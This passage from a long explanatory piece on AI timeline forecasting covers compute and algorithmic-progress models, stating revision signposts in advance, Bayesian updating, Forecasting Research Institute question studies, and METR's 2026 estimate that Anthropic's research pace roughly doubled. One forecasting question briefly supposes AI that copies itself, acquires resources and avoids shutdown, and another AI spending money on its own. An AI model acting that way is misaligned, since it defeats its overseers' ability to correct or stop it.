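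Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for AGI because it would be a harder and less well-defined target, but efficiency turned out to improve faster on hard problems, where researchers hadn't yet found the easy gains.

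She discussed which inputs mattered most and gave readers a way to change them. But the model used single values for several of the important ones, including algorithmic efficiency. The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn pointed out that this made the forecast overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's typical forecast.

A distribution for algorithmic progress would have helped only if it was wide enough. In a later forecasting tournament, superforecasters' answers about image recognition implied gains of 23% to 58% a year, and experts' answers implied 41% to 70%. A simulation with ranges based on those groups would have given a 200% gain almost no probability. A forecaster should check the ranges of the least-researched inputs before trusting a sensitivity analysis, since those ranges are the most likely to be too narrow.

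Tom Davidson's 2023 model added AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, he predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a 10,000-sample simulation of the model and a ranking of its inputs that Epoch AI calls superficial.

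The effect of one input in Davidson's model depended heavily on the others. An example from discussion of *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds* is the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel. The same increase in that penalty added five years with Davidson's best-guess inputs, three with another participant's preferred inputs and two with aggressive ones. A five-year delay read from a tornado chart would therefore be wrong for anyone who disagreed with Davidson about the rest of the model.

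*Takeoff speeds update crunch time* reran the model with newer data and predicted full automation of the economy around 2030. It has effective compute growing about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the original. Astral Codex Ten gives 10.7 and 3.6, but both sources show that the original model greatly underestimated this growth.

The rerun also changed another input. Because AI could already do perhaps 1% to 10% of AI research tasks, the update cut the computing power needed for AGI from 10³⁶ operations to about 10³². Covering those four orders of magnitude would take ten years at 2.5-fold annual growth but less than four at 12-fold. Faster growth therefore explains only part of the move to 2030, and how large a part depends on which input you change first.

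### Errors that every run shares

The structure of Cotra's model held up fairly well, but one of its inputs was wrong. The AI 2027 timelines model had a flaw in its structure instead. It accidentally left out diminishing returns to software research, so every run treated each improvement as no harder to find than the last, which is equivalent to setting β to zero in the later models.

β is one of the two inputs that matter most in Kwa's model, but the old model left it out. Sampling the old model's other inputs a million times wouldn't have exposed the omission, because there was no β to vary. Correcting it, along with an overestimate of how much early AI would help, moved the forecast for the superhuman coder about two years later. Adding computing power for experiments, which the old model had also left out, delayed it by about another year.

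A second model can help, but only where its structure differs from the first. Kwa saw his results as a sign that the AI Futures Model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification. His results also suggest that a forecast of the early 2030s didn't depend on superexponential horizons. But he based his model on that one and kept its equation for software progress and its S-shaped link between effective compute and automation. If the equation or the link is wrong, both models may be wrong in the same direction. Both models also leave out how AI's effects on the wider economy would feed back into AI development.

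The measurements that go into a model can have the same weakness. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), many reasonable changes to the calculations left recent horizons within their wide confidence intervals. The author thought the choice of tasks was a more important source of uncertainty. METR can estimate part of that uncertainty by varying which of its tasks it uses, but this can't show how AI would do at kinds of work the tasks don't include.

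Forecasters can allow for errors they don't know about. In December 2025, Lifland's model gave a median of late 2030 for AC, but he set his own median at mid-2032, mostly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found and possible shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the AI 2027 model and was later glad he had. By November 2026, though, progress had led him to move his forecasts earlier, so always adding time for unknown errors can also be a mistake.

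Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent groups challenge the core assumptions of influential models and compare the models' predictions with what happens. Kwa wanted to test his model on data from before 2026 but doubted he could, because AI had automated so little research before 2025. Forecasters will have to judge models like his mainly on data from after the forecast.

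## Stating in advance what evidence would change the forecast

New data can test a forecast only if the forecaster has decided beforehand how different results would change it. Otherwise she can nearly always interpret the data to fit the date she already has. A usable statement takes the form "if measure M is above (or below) X on date D, my median moves to Y".

The AC forecaster could write such a statement for her measured-trend condition, which requires the 50% time horizon to grow from 60 hours at the end of 2026 to 1,920 hours two years later. With steady exponential growth, it would reach about 340 hours at the end of 2027. If her median for AC is mid-2030, she might write: "If METR's longest published 50% horizon is below 300 hours on 31 December 2027, my median moves to early 2032. Otherwise, it moves to late 2029."

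If she had stated only the first half, she would have committed to a later date after slow progress but to nothing after fast progress. She also has to say what she will do if METR publishes no figure that year, and whether the central estimate counts when its confidence interval is wide. In Assumption-Based Planning, a signpost is a sign that an assumption may be failing. A revision statement also gives the new forecast date.

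### What makes a signpost useful

A signpost has to appear early enough to act on. The horizon at the end of 2027 comes a year before the AC deadline, which leaves time to change a hiring plan. A figure from November 2028 would be more accurate, but it would come too late to be of much use.

The signpost also has to be much more likely if the assumption holds than if it fails, or vice versa. The share of code that AI writes is a poor signpost because a high share is likely whether or not AI is close to automating research. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025 at the latest. Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, objects that Anthropic's staff reported a speedup of only 20–40% while AI was probably writing most of the company's committed code.

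Someone other than the forecaster has to be able to judge the result. Lines of code are easy to count, but the speedup of engineers matters more and is hard for outsiders to check. For questions that no obvious source can settle, *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) suggests a "resolution council" that gives its own verdict. The panel that decides whether AC has arrived could also do this job. Forecasters can improve a question by writing down a few imaginary cases in which its wording would give the wrong answer, then changing the wording.

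### How far a signpost should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a condition after the forecaster sees a signpost:

P(condition given signpost) = P(condition) × P(signpost given condition) / P(signpost)

Suppose the forecaster gives the measured-trend condition a 70% chance of holding. She thinks the chance that the horizon reaches 300 hours by the end of 2027 is 80% if the condition holds and 30% if it fails.

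Out of 100 possible futures, the condition holds in 70 and fails in 30. The signpost appears in 56 of the 70 and nine of the 30, or 65 futures in all. If it appears, the probability that the condition holds rises from 70% to 86% (56 of 65). If it doesn't appear, the probability falls to 40% (14 of 35).

Missing the signpost would lower her probability by 30 points, while seeing it would raise it by only 16, because she already expected to see it. Weighted by their chances, the two results average to the 70% she started with. This must be true of any honest set of revision statements, because if every result she can imagine would raise her probability, she should raise it now.

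The effect on the probability of AC is smaller. With the other rows of the AC table unchanged and the same 15% chance of a fallback route, the probability of AC by the end of 2028 rises from 29% to 32% if she sees the signpost and falls to 23% if she doesn't. Strong evidence about one condition may only slightly change the probability of the milestone, because the other conditions still have to hold.

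She can use the rule again for a second signpost, but only with probabilities that take the first into account. If a second benchmark tests the same models on similar tasks, a good score was already likely once the horizon passed 300 hours, so that score should barely change her forecast.

### Choosing between signposts

In decision theory, the expected value of information is how much knowing something before a decision improves the outcome, on average. Suppose a software company plans to sell a service in 2029 that works only if the horizon reaches 1,920 hours. It can maintain an older product as a backup for $1 million. If it drops the older product and the horizon falls short, it loses $3 million.

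At 70%, dropping the product has an expected cost of $900,000, so the company drops it. If it can wait for the 300-hour signpost, it will drop the product only if the signpost appears. The expected cost then falls to $620,000, so waiting is worth up to $280,000.

A more dramatic signpost would be a horizon of 1,000 hours on the same date. Suppose this happens in 10% of the cases where the condition holds and 1% of the cases where it fails. Seeing it would raise the belief to 96%, but the chance of seeing it is only 7%, and not seeing it would lower the belief only to 68%. The company would drop the old product either way, so this signpost has no value for its decision.

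A forecaster who has no particular decision in mind can measure how much uncertainty a signpost removes on average. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no question with probability *p* is its entropy:

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Uncertainty, measured as entropy in bits, is 1 when *p* is 50% and 0 when the answer is certain. At 70% it is 0.88. The 300-hour signpost reduces it to 0.72 on average, which removes 19% of the uncertainty, while the 1,000-hour signpost removes only 3%.

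### Conditional trees

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute used almost exactly this measure in *Conditional Trees* (2024) to look for good questions about AI risk. A conditional tree is a simplified dependency graph that shows how the probability of a final outcome changes depending on whether each event happens. Their final outcome was AI causing human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a world population below 5,000.

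Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the chance of extinction, then named events at successive dates, usually 2030, 2050 and 2070. Each event had to be at least 10% likely and change the estimate a lot if it happened. Interviewees could win $1,000 if their event became one of the best questions. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle.

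Eight superforecasters took about a minute to judge each of the 75 questions. After the list was filtered this way and some questions were added, they took longer to judge 13 of the interview questions and ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. A separate group of 11 experts each answered a few of the questions.

| Question | Average share of uncertainty removed (superforecasters) |
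| --- | --- |
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people by accident and the world's response doesn't reduce the risk | 6.3% |
| By 2030, AI keeps many people from voting, moving freely or using their money | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.7% |
| The best of the popular questions, on whether OpenAI will announce that it has solved alignment | 0.3% |

Among questions with answers due by 2030, the ones from interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For questions with later dates, the ratio was 11, but it wasn't statistically significant.

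The ratio is more reliable than the ranking. No question scored significantly higher than any other, and single respondents drove some of the averages. One superforecaster's answers show that an unlikely event can be informative when the final outcome is even less likely. This person gave the voting-and-money event only a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Half of the original estimate therefore came from futures containing this event, so the question removed 25% of the uncertainty.

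The quick filter was also poor at finding what experts wanted to know. The team added a question about AI spending money on its own, picked at random from the bottom half, and the experts ranked it second among the questions for 2030. Discarding signposts after a minute's thought may therefore lose good ones.

The superforecasters also judged all 16 combinations of answers to four top questions. Considered separately, the four events would have multiplied the average estimate of extinction risk by about 13, 2, 23 and 2.4. Together those factors multiply to more than 1,400, which would turn an average estimate of 0.25% into an impossible 350%. When asked about all four events together, the superforecasters raised their estimates about 11-fold. The comparison is loose, because their starting estimates had changed by then and one person can dominate an average, but it is still a clear reason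 not to combine the effects of signposts that were judged separately.

All these scores depend on how much people expect to change their minds, and nobody will know whether they do until the questions start to resolve in 2030. Two superforecasters raised their estimates of extinction risk about fourfold within a year, before any of the questions had resolved. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events in those months or the exercise itself may have caused this.

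The method also takes a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview and using language models for some of the work. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) later built a system of AI agents that wrote 1,499 forecasting questions and resolved them several months later. Such a system could greatly reduce the work, though it doesn't show that the questions would be informative about an event decades away. Someone forecasting AC probably needs only a couple of hours with two or three people who disagree to find better signposts than she would think of alone. She should ask them for likely events, because McCaslin and colleagues found that interviewees drifted towards dramatic ones.

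### Signposts for people who disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute also looked for near-term events that would bring the views of two opposing groups closer together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI worked on this for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

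Participants forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said this was because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

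The researchers judged each question by how much its answer was expected to narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, the answer was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

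Many popular topics, including near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, weren't strong signposts for this dispute either, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Both groups thought AI would probably outdo people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

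One question can settle a large disagreement between two forecasters if they disagree only about its answer. Suppose both think AC has an 80% chance of arriving by 2028 if compute keeps growing and a 10% chance if it doesn't. One gives continued growth a 90% chance and the other 20%, so their forecasts for AC are 73% and 24%. Once they know whether compute has grown, both will forecast 80% or both will forecast 10%. So although the Forecasting Research Institute argues that two sides would probably disagree less already if one question could settle a large disagreement, that isn't always true.

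Some disputes about AI dates have this form, particularly those about how fast horizons double, so signposts may work better for them than they did for extinction. Signposts work badly when people think about the problem in different terms. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests using the other person's breakdown of the question with one's own probabilities. If the AC forecaster and a critic both fill in her table, they can find the row where their probabilities differ most and choose a signpost for it. If the critic can't use her rows, they probably disagree about something she left out.

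Failure to converge also happens outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had done joint research with opponents. About 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% gave more complicated answers, such as that they had learned when each side's theory applies.

### Anthropic's prediction as a test

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By that it meant AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and can run as millions of copies. In November 2025, Greenblatt put the chance of such AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

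He first made the prediction testable by interpreting "powerful AI" as AI that could run AI research without people, do the remote part of scientific research at most companies, and do the vast majority of remote office jobs. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed.

Anthropic had published hardly any predictions for the months in between, so Greenblatt derived some from the AI 2027 scenario, in which comparable AI appears in September 2027. He judged that AI in October 2025 had reached the level the scenario predicted for June 2025. The scenario's remaining 27 months had to fit into the 17 months before March 2027, so he shortened every stage to roughly 60% of its original length.

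The table's last column gives the position in November 2026, based on the evidence from METR, OpenAI and the AI Futures Project described earlier.

| Date | Milestone | Position in November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | Engineers work 1.8 times as fast, and AI usually completes tasks that take a day | Reached by METR's figures, but not on OpenAI's own tasks |
| June 2026 | Engineers work almost three times as fast, and AI usually completes two-week tasks | Task length missed, speedup disputed |
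| September 2026 | Engineers work five times as fast, and AI usually completes tasks of many months | Task length missed by a wide margin, speedup supported only by staff reports |
| October or November 2026 | AI usually completes huge new software projects that are easy to check, such as rewriting the Rust compiler in another language | Partly reached |
| December 2026 | AI does all research engineering | Not yet due |
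| February 2027 | AI does all AI research | Not yet due |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | Not yet due |

Greenblatt halved METR's horizons to compare them with ordinary engineering inside an AI company. The best models reached a horizon of one 40-hour working week in November, which becomes 20 hours, well over one working day and far less than two working weeks. But the horizon on OpenAI's own tasks is two hours, about a twentieth of METR's figure rather than half, although Anthropic may be ahead of OpenAI. Because the conversion is so uncertain, a forecaster can defend quite different verdicts on whether the same milestone has been met.

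The speedup is no easier to judge. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold coding uplift in April, enough for the June milestone, but Kokotajlo used a figure of 2 in August. The 12-fold productivity that staff reported to METR in the autumn would pass September's milestone too, but METR doesn't give that figure much weight. Greenblatt had estimated that engineers working ten times as fast would speed up overall AI progress by only about 70%, which is also the speedup that Lifland and colleagues now attribute to AI at Anthropic. Company-wide progress would have been better to track, though outsiders can't easily check that either.

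Anthropic's view has fared best on the milestone for large, easily checked projects. A later Redwood Research post reports that AI can often do such work, which is a little weaker than the milestone's "usually".

Greenblatt also said how he would revise his own forecasts. If, by June 2026, engineers were working at least three times as fast and AI usually completed tasks several weeks long, his median for the full automation of AI research would move to about mid-2029. He would give full automation a 20% chance of arriving before May 2027 and powerful AI a 15% chance by early 2027. If 2026 instead went as he expected, with a speedup of 1.75 and AI completing almost day-long tasks by December, his dates would move slightly later. He could expect the most likely result to make his dates later because a less likely result would make them much earlier.

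By METR's measure, progress fell between those two cases. The trend he used pointed to a 16-hour horizon by the end of 2026, and the best models reached about 40 hours, but he had said only that such a result would shorten his timelines, not by how much. The AC forecaster could specify the amount with a sliding scale, committing to move the forecast date for a 1,920-hour horizon 4.8 months earlier for each doubling above the predicted path and 4.8 months later for each halving below it.

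Greenblatt acknowledges that the milestones are his reconstruction of what Anthropic might expect and that they assume fairly smooth progress, so missing one counts against that path more than against the final date. The AI Futures Project's model, restricted to runs that match METR's findings at Anthropic, now has a median of February 2027 for SAR, the same month as Greenblatt's milestone for AI doing all AI research. People were too hasty if they dismissed that milestone in September because AI couldn't yet do tasks that take many months.

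### Common faults

Forecasters can change a threshold after they know the result. If the horizon at the end of 2027 is 280 hours, the AC forecaster may decide that 250 would have been enough. Publishing a dated statement of the threshold beforehand prevents this, provided the statement also covers corrections to the data. Another 20% cut like METR's in March 2026 would turn 330 hours into 264, which is below her threshold. She could commit to using the figure METR gives on 31 March 2028, including any corrections made by then.

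Redefining the milestone is harder to spot. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for declaring o3, a 2025 model, to be AGI. The post warns that people whose predicted year arrives without AGI can call that year's best model AGI. It proposes the puzzle tests ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 as a check, but a single test is a poor substitute for a definition. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 under its standard conditions in September 2026, it said it was not claiming that the model was AGI.

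Forecasters are safer fixing the milestone's full definition in advance and naming who will judge whether it has been reached. If the definition has to change, the forecaster should give dates for both the old and the new version on the same day. When the AI Futures Project replaced the superhuman coder with the Automated Coder (AC), giving both dates would have shown readers how much of the later change in its forecast came from the definition.

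A signpost is of little use if every view predicts it. Suppose the horizon had a 60% chance, rather than 30%, of passing 300 hours even if the measured-trend condition failed. Seeing it pass 300 hours would then raise the forecaster's belief in the condition only from 70% to 76%. She may not notice this, since she is likely to think of her own forecast whenever she sees progress. Before adopting a signpost, she should ask someone who expects AC much later or much earlier how likely they think the event is. Greenblatt wanted events that Anthropic expected in 2026, that he did not expect, and that would change his mind if they happened.

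## Which assumptions moved the published forecasts, 2025 to 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecasters have moved their dates in both directions since AI 2027 came out. Two of the biggest moves came from changes in their assumption about how much AI speeds up AI research. In December 2025 they decided that early AI would help less than they had thought, and moved their dates later. In November 2026 METR estimated that AI was already helping a great deal, and the forecasters moved their dates much earlier.

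The table covers four updates. Their milestones differ, so the size of each change is more informative than the dates.

| Update | Forecaster and milestone | Earlier median | New median | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo, AGI | 2028 | End of 2030 | AI speeds up research less before it can do all coding |
| December 2025 | Lifland, superhuman coder (earlier) and AC (new) | 2030 | Mid-2032 | The same, plus slower growth in computing power and staff |
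| April 2026 | Kokotajlo, AC | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Time horizons double every 4 months instead of 5.5 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo, AC | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | The forecast combines coding uplift, revenue and time horizons |
| April and August 2026 | Lifland, AC | Mid-2032 | January 2030 | Time horizons double every 4.5 months, then the same three methods |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo, SAR | End of 2028 | 2027 | AI already makes progress 1.7 times as fast |
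| November 2026 | Lifland, SAR | About 2030 | 2027 | The same |

The TED-AI forecasts also moved earlier. Lifland's median was 2031 in April 2025, and the group later put the chance of arrival before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

Much of the December delay came from corrections to the model, such as adding diminishing returns, which the old version had left out. Lifland had partly allowed for this by setting his own April 2025 median more than two years later than his model's date. The corrections that followed the outside criticism moved the model's date later by most of that difference.

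Kokotajlo's April revision is easy to trace to a measured trend, but his August revision isn't. The uplift model, run once on his median inputs, gives May 2028, almost the same as his April date. The other six months must come from the revenue and horizon methods, from the weights he gave them, or from the difference between a single run and the median of many runs.

### Reality against AI 2027's pace

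In October 2025, Greenblatt judged that AI had only just reached the level AI 2027 predicted for June, so the scenario was about four months too fast. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which was five months ahead of the scenario. AI 2027 doesn't predict that speedup until about April 2027.

Greenblatt compared what AI could do, while Lifland and colleagues compared how much it was helping its developers. A scenario can predict one too early and the other too late. In late 2025, AI's abilities were behind the schedule in AI 2027. Someone who responded by delaying every stage of the scenario would also have delayed the acceleration, which then came early.

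Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, scored his own forecasts and other people's in October 2026. The forecasts had named the right drivers of progress but put the rates too low. Cotra's 2020 model had gone wrong in much the same way. Forecasters who check only whether their conditions still hold will miss this kind of error, so they also need to check the rates.

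### What METR did at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, the company meets it when capabilities improve twice as fast as they did at the fastest sustained rate before AI was helping much, and when AI is plausibly the cause. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached this point. It invited METR to look into the claim, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

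METR's staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. The staff held about 15 interviews and studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

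METR also read a private version of the risk report. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's private central estimate was just below two, and it thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

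METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 times the normal rate of progress can decide which obligations apply under a safety rule, but it hardly matters for a forecast. A milestone two years away at the normal rate would arrive less than a week later at 1.97 times that rate than at 2 times.

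### Two years of progress in one

METR's main evidence was Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR compared how fast scores had grown since October 2025 with how fast they grew before, and the result depended on which models it included and how it analyzed the data.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| METR's main benchmark estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
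| Range across other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's published figure for Haiku 5.5, without the newest internal models | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 to 3 plausible |

The 1.4 figure is well below METR's overall judgement, and METR offers two explanations, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the growth since then look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the company's own trend is probably the better guide to its pace.

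METR also cautions, according to Infobae, that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 25% higher than the one METR used, the pace increased 1.6-fold rather than doubling. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that there was some disagreement among METR's staff, although the organisation stood by its estimate that the pace had doubled.

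The newest data came from three unreleased models whose training runs finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that these models rule out the possibility that Mythos was a single jump and progress otherwise continued at its old rate. He writes that someone looking only at public models could still argue for that reading.

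A one-time jump and a lasting acceleration lead to different dates. Suppose a milestone was four years of normal progress away in October 2025, and Anthropic then made two years of that progress in one year. If its pace now returns to normal, the milestone arrives in October 2028, a year earlier than expected. If the doubled pace continues, it arrives in October 2027.

### The cause of the speedup, and the redactions

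METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Rodriguez explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but can't account for how long it has lasted. METR's guess of 80% for AI's share applies to October 2026, and the share was probably smaller in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that AI working on its own would soon contribute more.

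Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. A forecaster who uses the figure is therefore relying on METR's judgement.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speedup would help other companies go faster and so increase the risks that worry METR. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks".

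METR published another set of evaluations on November 20, this time of public models. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Their conclusion is consistent with the evidence from inside Anthropic, but it can't confirm how fast the company is progressing or why.

### From a doubled pace to 1.7

The AI Futures Model takes AI's own contribution to the pace as an input, so Lifland and colleagues had to separate it from the other causes. Their figure of 1.7 is consistent with more than one way of separating them.

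If AI and the other causes multiply each other, AI's 80% share becomes an exponent:

AI's part = 2^0.8 = 1.74

The other causes then contribute a factor of 2^0.2, or 1.15, which multiplied by AI's factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, gives 2. Alternatively, the forecaster can remove 80% of the extra speed. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, and AI raises it from 1.2 to 2, a factor of 1.67. AI's factor rounds to 1.7 under both methods.

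The table applies the first two methods to other values from METR's assessment.

| Overall pace | Source | AI's part, using the exponent | AI's part, removing 80% of the extra speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 | METR's lower value | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| 2 | METR's central value | 1.74 | 1.67 |
| 3 | METR's upper value | 2.41 | 2.14 |

The result also depends on AI's share of the acceleration. If that share was 50% instead of 80%, the first method gives 1.41 for a doubled pace, about the same as it would give for a pace of 1.54 at 80%.

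According to Zvi, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's lower value, 1.23, is in the middle of that range, so it would be little surprise. The case for a large revision in November therefore depends on METR's central estimate being roughly right.

### Keeping only the simulated futures that match

Lifland and colleagues applied Bayes' rule by simulation. They kept only the AI Futures Model's simulated futures in which AI's part of the speedup in November 2026 matched METR's findings. The median arrival date for SAR in those futures was February 2027.

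Even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's from August, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times or more by November, so fewer than 400 of 10,000 simulated futures would meet that condition.

The filter changes the current pace and also the other inputs that tend to go with it. In the median surviving future, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. According to McCandlish's summary, METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The two claims are compatible, since a median researcher doesn't make those contributions either. But METR's staff asked for AI-designed tests and judged none of them useful, which is a reason to doubt that AI's taste is already that good.

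Filtering also explains why the forecasters now agree more than before. Lifland's median for SAR moved by about three years and Kokotajlo's by one to two. Before the update, they disagreed partly about how much AI would be speeding up research by now, and much of that disagreement disappears once both accept the same figure of 1.7.

Accepting only futures close to 1.7 treats METR's estimate as certain. Suppose instead that a forecaster trusts the old model's 4% probability for that speedup and thinks the alternative is a speedup of about 1.2. METR's findings would have to be 24 times as likely under the higher figure as under the lower one to make the two figures equally probable. If the findings were only five times as likely, the probability of the higher figure would rise from 4% to 17%.

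That calculation probably relies too much on the old model, which left a lot out. The 4% may just show that the model's ranges were too narrow. Lifland and colleagues also had other evidence, although METR's assessment influenced them most. Still, February 2027 isn't the right new median for people who share the doubts built into the old model.

When Lifland and colleagues also required AI's part of the speedup to be 1.2 in May 2026, the remaining futures reached SAR later than with the November condition alone, because a typical future that matches only the November figure has even faster growth. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is still fast. The extra speed grows from 0.2 to 0.7, which implies a doubling time of 3.3 months.

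For comparison, if the multiplier rose from 1.1 in May to 1.7 in November, the extra speed above 1 would double every 2.1 months. If it kept doubling at that rate, AI would be speeding up progress fivefold by late April 2027. Starting from 1.2 in May, it would take until late July. A difference of 0.1 in the estimate for last May therefore moves the date by three months, and few people outside the companies could say which value is right.

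Another weakness of the filter is that it keeps the structure of a model that had just failed a test. Lifland and colleagues looked for wrong inputs and missing mechanisms that could explain the failure but reached no strong conclusions. If the acceleration came from a cause the model leaves out, the filter will attribute it to whichever input best reproduces it, and the resulting dates could be too early or too late.

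### The simpler extrapolations

Lifland and colleagues also used several methods that don't depend on the full model.

| Method | SAR arrives |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
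| Extend the extra research uplift that comes with each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use a small model by Tom Davidson | During 2027 |
| Filter the full model to match 1.7 | February 2027 |

The research-taste method is the most useful check, because it puts SAR in 2027 even without any further speedup from automation. It assumes only that the recent pace will last another year and that the estimated distance to SAR isn't badly wrong.

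The two dates for uplift per ECI point come from different assumptions about the past. If the uplift reported by Anthropic's staff is accurate, SAR arrives in December 2027. If there was no meaningful automation a year ago, the whole speedup has happened since, so growth has been steeper and SAR arrives in July.

The reported-uplift method gives the latest date. That date may be too late, because the method assumes ordinary exponential growth, or too early, because staff may exaggerate the uplift they report. Davidson's model relies on a bigger assumption, that progress in software alone can keep accelerating, which is one of the main points in dispute. If it can, the model puts superintelligence about a year away.

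The agreement between these methods is weaker support than it looks, because every row that uses recent data relies heavily on one company, Anthropic, and most of them rely on its benchmark scores or its staff's opinions. If those scores overstate Anthropic's progress, several of the dates move later together.

### More chips for experiments

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the most detailed case against the revision. Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but later became less comfortable with it.

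One of his objections is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in the compute that researchers use for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, if experimental compute grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would become 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Other factors would then need to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.6 for the pace to double. If the speedup were 1.3, METR's lower value, experimental compute would account for almost all of it.

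Tadepalli thinks experimental compute grew faster than usual. When AI makes researchers more productive, each can make good use of more chips, so a sensible company would provide more. He expects the extra compute to matter roughly as much as AI's direct help. If the two factors were equal and multiplied to exactly 2, AI's direct help would be a factor of 1.41 instead of 1.7.

If Anthropic gave researchers more chips because AI had made them more productive, then AI indirectly caused that part of the speedup too, which complicates his argument. It would be fair to credit AI with that part, but the distinction between more chips and better AI still matters for forecasting, because a company can move chips from other uses to experiments only until it runs short, while better AI might go on helping.

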